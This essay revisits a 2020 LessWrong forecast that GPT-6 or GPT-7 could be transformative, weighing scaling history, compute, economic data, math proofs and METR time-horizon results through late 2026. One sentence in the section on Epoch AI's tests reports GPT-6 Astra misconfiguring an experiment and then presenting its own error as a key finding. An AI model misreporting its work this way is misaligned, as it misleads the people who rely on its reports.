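In reply, a LessWrong user called janus pointed out that smooth improvement can still produce sudden success. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and any serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. nostalgebraist added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed performance on two tasks jumping at around 100 billion parameters. So nostalgebraist could be right about the underlying skill even if users would see stages, as orthonormal argued.

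### Stages within one training run

The best evidence for stages comes from watching a single model learn. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and an even smaller transformer that learned to fit lines to data. They tracked the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is w² for a single parameter w, that volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4.

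Plateaus in λ divided the language model's training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then longer common phrases. Next it built, in two steps, a mechanism that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. This mechanism let the model learn from its prompt. Training runs from different random starting points went through similar stages. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also finds that small models learn abruptly between two plateaus in the loss.

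Orthonormal's stages, however, separate finished models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each began with fresh parameters and went through their own early stages. Finished models differ in how far they got, which depends on their size, data and training. The two kinds of stage would match if every model learned abilities in the same order and larger ones got further. That is plausible, but an experiment on two tiny models can't test it, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models.

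Their model also shows that whether a model counts as having an ability depends heavily on how the ability is defined. With 3 million parameters, it learned a simple way of using its prompt, yet GPT-2, which was 500 times larger, is usually described as mostly lacking this ability. A stage that seems to begin with GPT-3 may have begun much earlier, in a form too weak for the usual tests to detect.

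### From GPT-3 to GPT-6

Orthonormal's forecast named GPT-6, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It differs from GPT-3 in more than size. The table lists the main changes and includes rough training compute estimates by the research group Epoch AI for GPT-4 Turbo (a cheaper successor to the original GPT-4) and GPT-4.5.

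| Model | Operations in training | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Next-word prediction on text |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Human feedback, image input, longer prompts |
| GPT-4.5 | about 6 × 10²⁵ | Larger training run |
| GPT-5 | fewer than GPT-4.5 | Separate fast and reasoning models, with a router to choose between them |
| GPT-6 Astra | probably more than GPT-4.5 (forecast) | Partly looped layers, much better use of ordinary software |

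With GPT-3.5, OpenAI began fine-tuning its models on people's judgments of their output, so users could state what they wanted instead of writing a pattern for the model to continue. Later versions also gained tools, such as web search. By GPT-5, the name referred to a system of several models, which Afridi and colleagues say makes versions difficult to compare.

GPT models did not keep growing at the old rate. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and at that rate training GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up the training that follows next-word prediction.

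GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a test of size without reasoning training, and many people found it disappointing. But it wasn't a very strong test. Epoch AI estimates that it used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4 Turbo, and the formula Gwern used in 2020 implies that tripling compute reduces the loss by just 5%.

One can reasonably argue that none of this amounted to a cognitive breakthrough. The models are still transformers that are first trained to predict text, and researchers used reinforcement learning long before GPT-3. Gwern expected GPT-3's successors to use it along with images, and even Byrnes thought OpenAI had left them out because of its priorities. Reasoning training also depends on scale, because a model has to get some answers right before training can reward it.

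Reasoning training is arguably a breakthrough because it changed both what a model learns from and what it can compute. If GPT-3 has to answer at once, there is a hard limit on how many sequential steps it can compute, and making it wider doesn't remove that limit. OpenAI attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets" on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as next-word training.

The first reading fits orthonormal's wording better, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a bigger text predictor would have been enough. Testing that claim would require training a model with GPT-3's design and objective on as much compute as GPT-6, with nothing else added, but no company has much reason to pay for that.

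## How soon was it expected, and has it happened?

"Developmental Stages of GPTs" named two model versions but gave no year for either. Within a few weeks, other people on LessWrong supplied years. Their forecasts depended heavily on how quickly companies would pay for larger models.

### Jones's overhang

Orthonormal thought one advantage of transformative AI arriving soon was that it made a hardware overhang less likely. If developers build such an AI as soon as computers are good enough, there isn't much spare computing power for it to expand into. Andy Jones, another LessWrong writer, replied in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted the same month, that the overhang might already exist, because GPT-3 had been so cheap that a large company could immediately pay for a model 100 times bigger.

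Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. At the same rate, 100 times as much computing would cost $500 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so a $1 billion project would take roughly 1% of their combined annual spending on both. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from the market.

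Computing could also get cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed data-centre chips that cost $10,000 and did 30 trillion operations a second, which comes to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day if the chips last a year. A $1,000 gaming card could do up to 125 trillion, which would lower the price to about $25 per petaflop/s-day. At those prices, a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would cost $3.6 billion or $91 million. Jones doubted that anyone could reach the lower price in practice, and assumed a cost of about $1 billion.

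Several things could still get in the way:

- OpenAI's researchers expected their scaling formula to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used.
- Connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500, and might need new algorithms.
- GPT-3 had used about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales of data-centre chips, so one project 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's supply.

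The supply of training text was less of a worry. Jones estimated that a 1,000-fold scale-up would need 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books contain more than that.

Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". If a model 1,000 times larger was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, Jones thought investors might eventually spend $1 trillion on a single model. Otherwise, progress would slow and the world would get "merely HyperGoogle".

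One reader asked why Google, which invented the transformer, hadn't already built something much larger. A commenter answered that OpenAI's rivals had the money but didn't believe in scaling, and lacked "the courage of their convictions".

That commenter understood the situation better than Jones did. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones called his essay "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He had been so struck by GPT-3 that he switched to working on AI safety, and he had wrongly assumed that other people would react almost as strongly. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger models, but persuading them to pay had turned out much harder than he expected.

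OpenAI took years to scale up that far. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used about 200 times as much compute as GPT-3, came out in February 2025. But Jones was right that the money existed. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow.

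### From version numbers to years

On 9 August 2020, a LessWrong user asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of transformative AI, assuming from the two essays that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it" and that projects 100 times larger were only months away.

One person answered 2021, 2022 and 2025. In their scenario, Google would offer a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 by the end of 2020, and governments would start a race on the scale of the Manhattan Project. By the end of 2021, one country or laboratory would secretly have a GPT-5-sized model. Researchers would use it to help design a successor that would be transformative in 2022.

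Another user objected that a 90% chance by 2025 left less than 10% for everything that could go wrong. The scaling hypothesis might be false. Transformative AI might need 10 billion times more compute rather than a thousand times more, or it might need better designs and training environments. Engineers might struggle to train such large models, chip factories might not keep up, or a war might interrupt the work. The objector thought at least one of these was 50% likely or more, and gave the scaling hypothesis only about even odds of being true.

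The reply was that the 90% applied only if both assumptions in the question were true. It is therefore not the overall chance of transformative AI by 2025, which also depends on how likely the assumptions were. Suppose there was a 50% chance that scaling would work and, if so, a 40% chance of a 100-fold increase within months. The chance of both would be 20%, and 90% of that is 18%. Other ways of reaching transformative AI by 2025 would add a little more.

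The word "might" causes another problem. The claim that GPT-6 might be transformative could be true even if the odds were only one in ten, and that isn't enough to justify a 90% probability. The person who answered had in effect assumed that GPT-6 would be transformative and estimated how long it would take to build, which leaves out most of what people disagreed about.

The conditional forecast was never tested, because the 100-fold projects didn't appear within months. The scenario that accompanied the forecast was clearly wrong, though.

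### Scoring the 2030 scenario

Another person gave 2024, 2030 and 2040, and described a scenario in which transformative AI arrives between 2028 and 2030. Several of the scenario's milestones are now due. This person was 90% confident that deep learning could produce transformative AI with enough compute and data and the right design, which might not be a transformer.

| Milestone | What happened |
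|---|---|
| Microsoft releases the first trillion-parameter model in 2020 | No. Google described one in January 2021 |
| Nvidia is worth $1 trillion by about 2022 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Call centres are fully automated by the end of 2023 | No |
| Personal virtual assistants are common by the end of 2023 | Roughly, thanks to ChatGPT |
| Cars can drive themselves anywhere by the end of 2023 | No |
| A 100-trillion-parameter model appears in 2024 | No such model is publicly known |
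| That model writes new mathematical proofs | Models did this, but later |
| Companies build data centres costing $1–10 billion in 2025–2026 | Yes, and more expensive ones |
| Nvidia is worth $5 trillion by about 2026 | Yes, in October 2025 |
| World economic growth reaches 5–10% a year in 2025–2026 | No, it is still around 3% |

The scenario was most accurate about investment, where it was if anything too cautious. In the scenario, large countries build computers of one to five gigawatts by 2028–2030, but private companies are already planning sites of that size. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion.

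The post was least accurate about how quickly people would use the technology. One commenter warned about this in 2020, citing driverless cars. Five teams finished a driverless race in the desert in 2005, but Waymo didn't start testing on public roads without a safety driver until 2017. Call centres and cars both need systems that rarely fail, and a good demonstration isn't evidence that a system is that reliable.

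The parameter forecast failed because the rule for choosing a model's size changed. In 2020, OpenAI's results suggested that with 10 times more compute, developers should make a model about 5 times larger. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text, and that they should increase both equally. With 100 times more compute, a model should be 25 times larger under the old rule, but only 10 times larger under the new one, with 10 times more training text. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, therefore predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for models that use all their parameters on every token.

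### How big is a GPT-6?

A forecast about GPT-6 is hard to score because the name doesn't indicate the model's size. The person who expected transformative AI in 2022 assumed each version would be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the one before.

We can use the lower figure to convert compute into an approximate version number. If C is a model's training compute divided by GPT-3's, and each version takes 100 times more, then

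version = 3 + ½ log₁₀ C.

GPT-4.5 used about 200 times GPT-3's compute, which puts it at 4.15 on this scale. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, but if it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4.5, it would be at 4.65. Reaching 6 would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, and no company has come close to that. However, the formula understates progress, because developers now get more out of each operation and also use reasoning training.

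Test scores don't suggest that a new version number means a big step either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 162. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which isn't a GPT, scores 164.

There are two forecasts, one about the products that OpenAI calls GPT-6 and GPT-7 and one about models at least a million times larger than GPT-3. Only the first can be judged now, and only in part, because GPT-7 doesn't exist yet.

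### The economy so far

As the 2030 scenario's author uses the word, "transformative" AI would have to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year today to between 9% and 30%. The world economy now doubles about every 23 years. It would double in 8 years at 9% growth, and in less than 3 years at 30%.

Nothing like this has happened. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. These are total increases after more than two years of building, so even 0.6% adds less than 0.3 percentage points to growth each year.

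The effect is so small mainly because the equipment is imported. Data-centre spending had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports. The US figure leaves out the gains to the countries that make the equipment, but total US spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, less than 1% of world output.

These gains also come from building AI, whereas the Industrial Revolution changed the economy because people used the machines. Furman sees some signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found small effects on productivity growth, along with small, mixed effects on jobs. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth had recently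 picked up, but probably for reasons that predate generative AI.

GPT-6 clearly fails the growth test and also fails The Gradient's productivity test, though it has had only three months to pass either. Orthonormal's definition depends only on what a model is capable of, so the slow response of firms and governments doesn't count against GPT-6.

### What the models can do

Mathematics is the strongest evidence in orthonormal's favour. In 2020, the 2030 scenario's author treated new proofs as a sign that transformative AI was getting close. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, describes an AI-made proof on the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, and a computer has checked another version. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that a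 research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run.

Progress on software is also fast. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) predicted in January that the longest horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had reached about 12. METR's original results had shown the horizon doubling about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's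 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their estimated length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could really be from about 5 to 28 hours.

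Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's newer tests include work that depends on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none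 of the models' evaluations useful.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would an employee's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

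A score of 65% doesn't save 65% of the labour, because someone has to find and fix the rest. But once a model meets the full standard, people can hand the task over to it, as Epoch AI has begun to do with basic charts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including these two, and none met the employee standard.

Jones's most extreme scenario was a model that could design better algorithms and hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up AI research at the company, and Newsroom America reports that it may have doubled the pace of progress there. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

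Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research sooner as a result. Progress might then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), leaving people little time to check that each new model was safe. Davidson now considers this more likely but far from inevitable, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which could become the bottleneck.

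On the current evidence, GPT-6 doesn't meet orthonormal's definition. To have an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, a model would have to take over a large share of ordinary work, and GPT-6 still can't do a research group's routine tasks without someone correcting it. But it is much closer to meeting the definition than one would guess from the GDP figures. If a model can help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, it's at least plausible that a GPT-7 could do most office work to an employee's standard.
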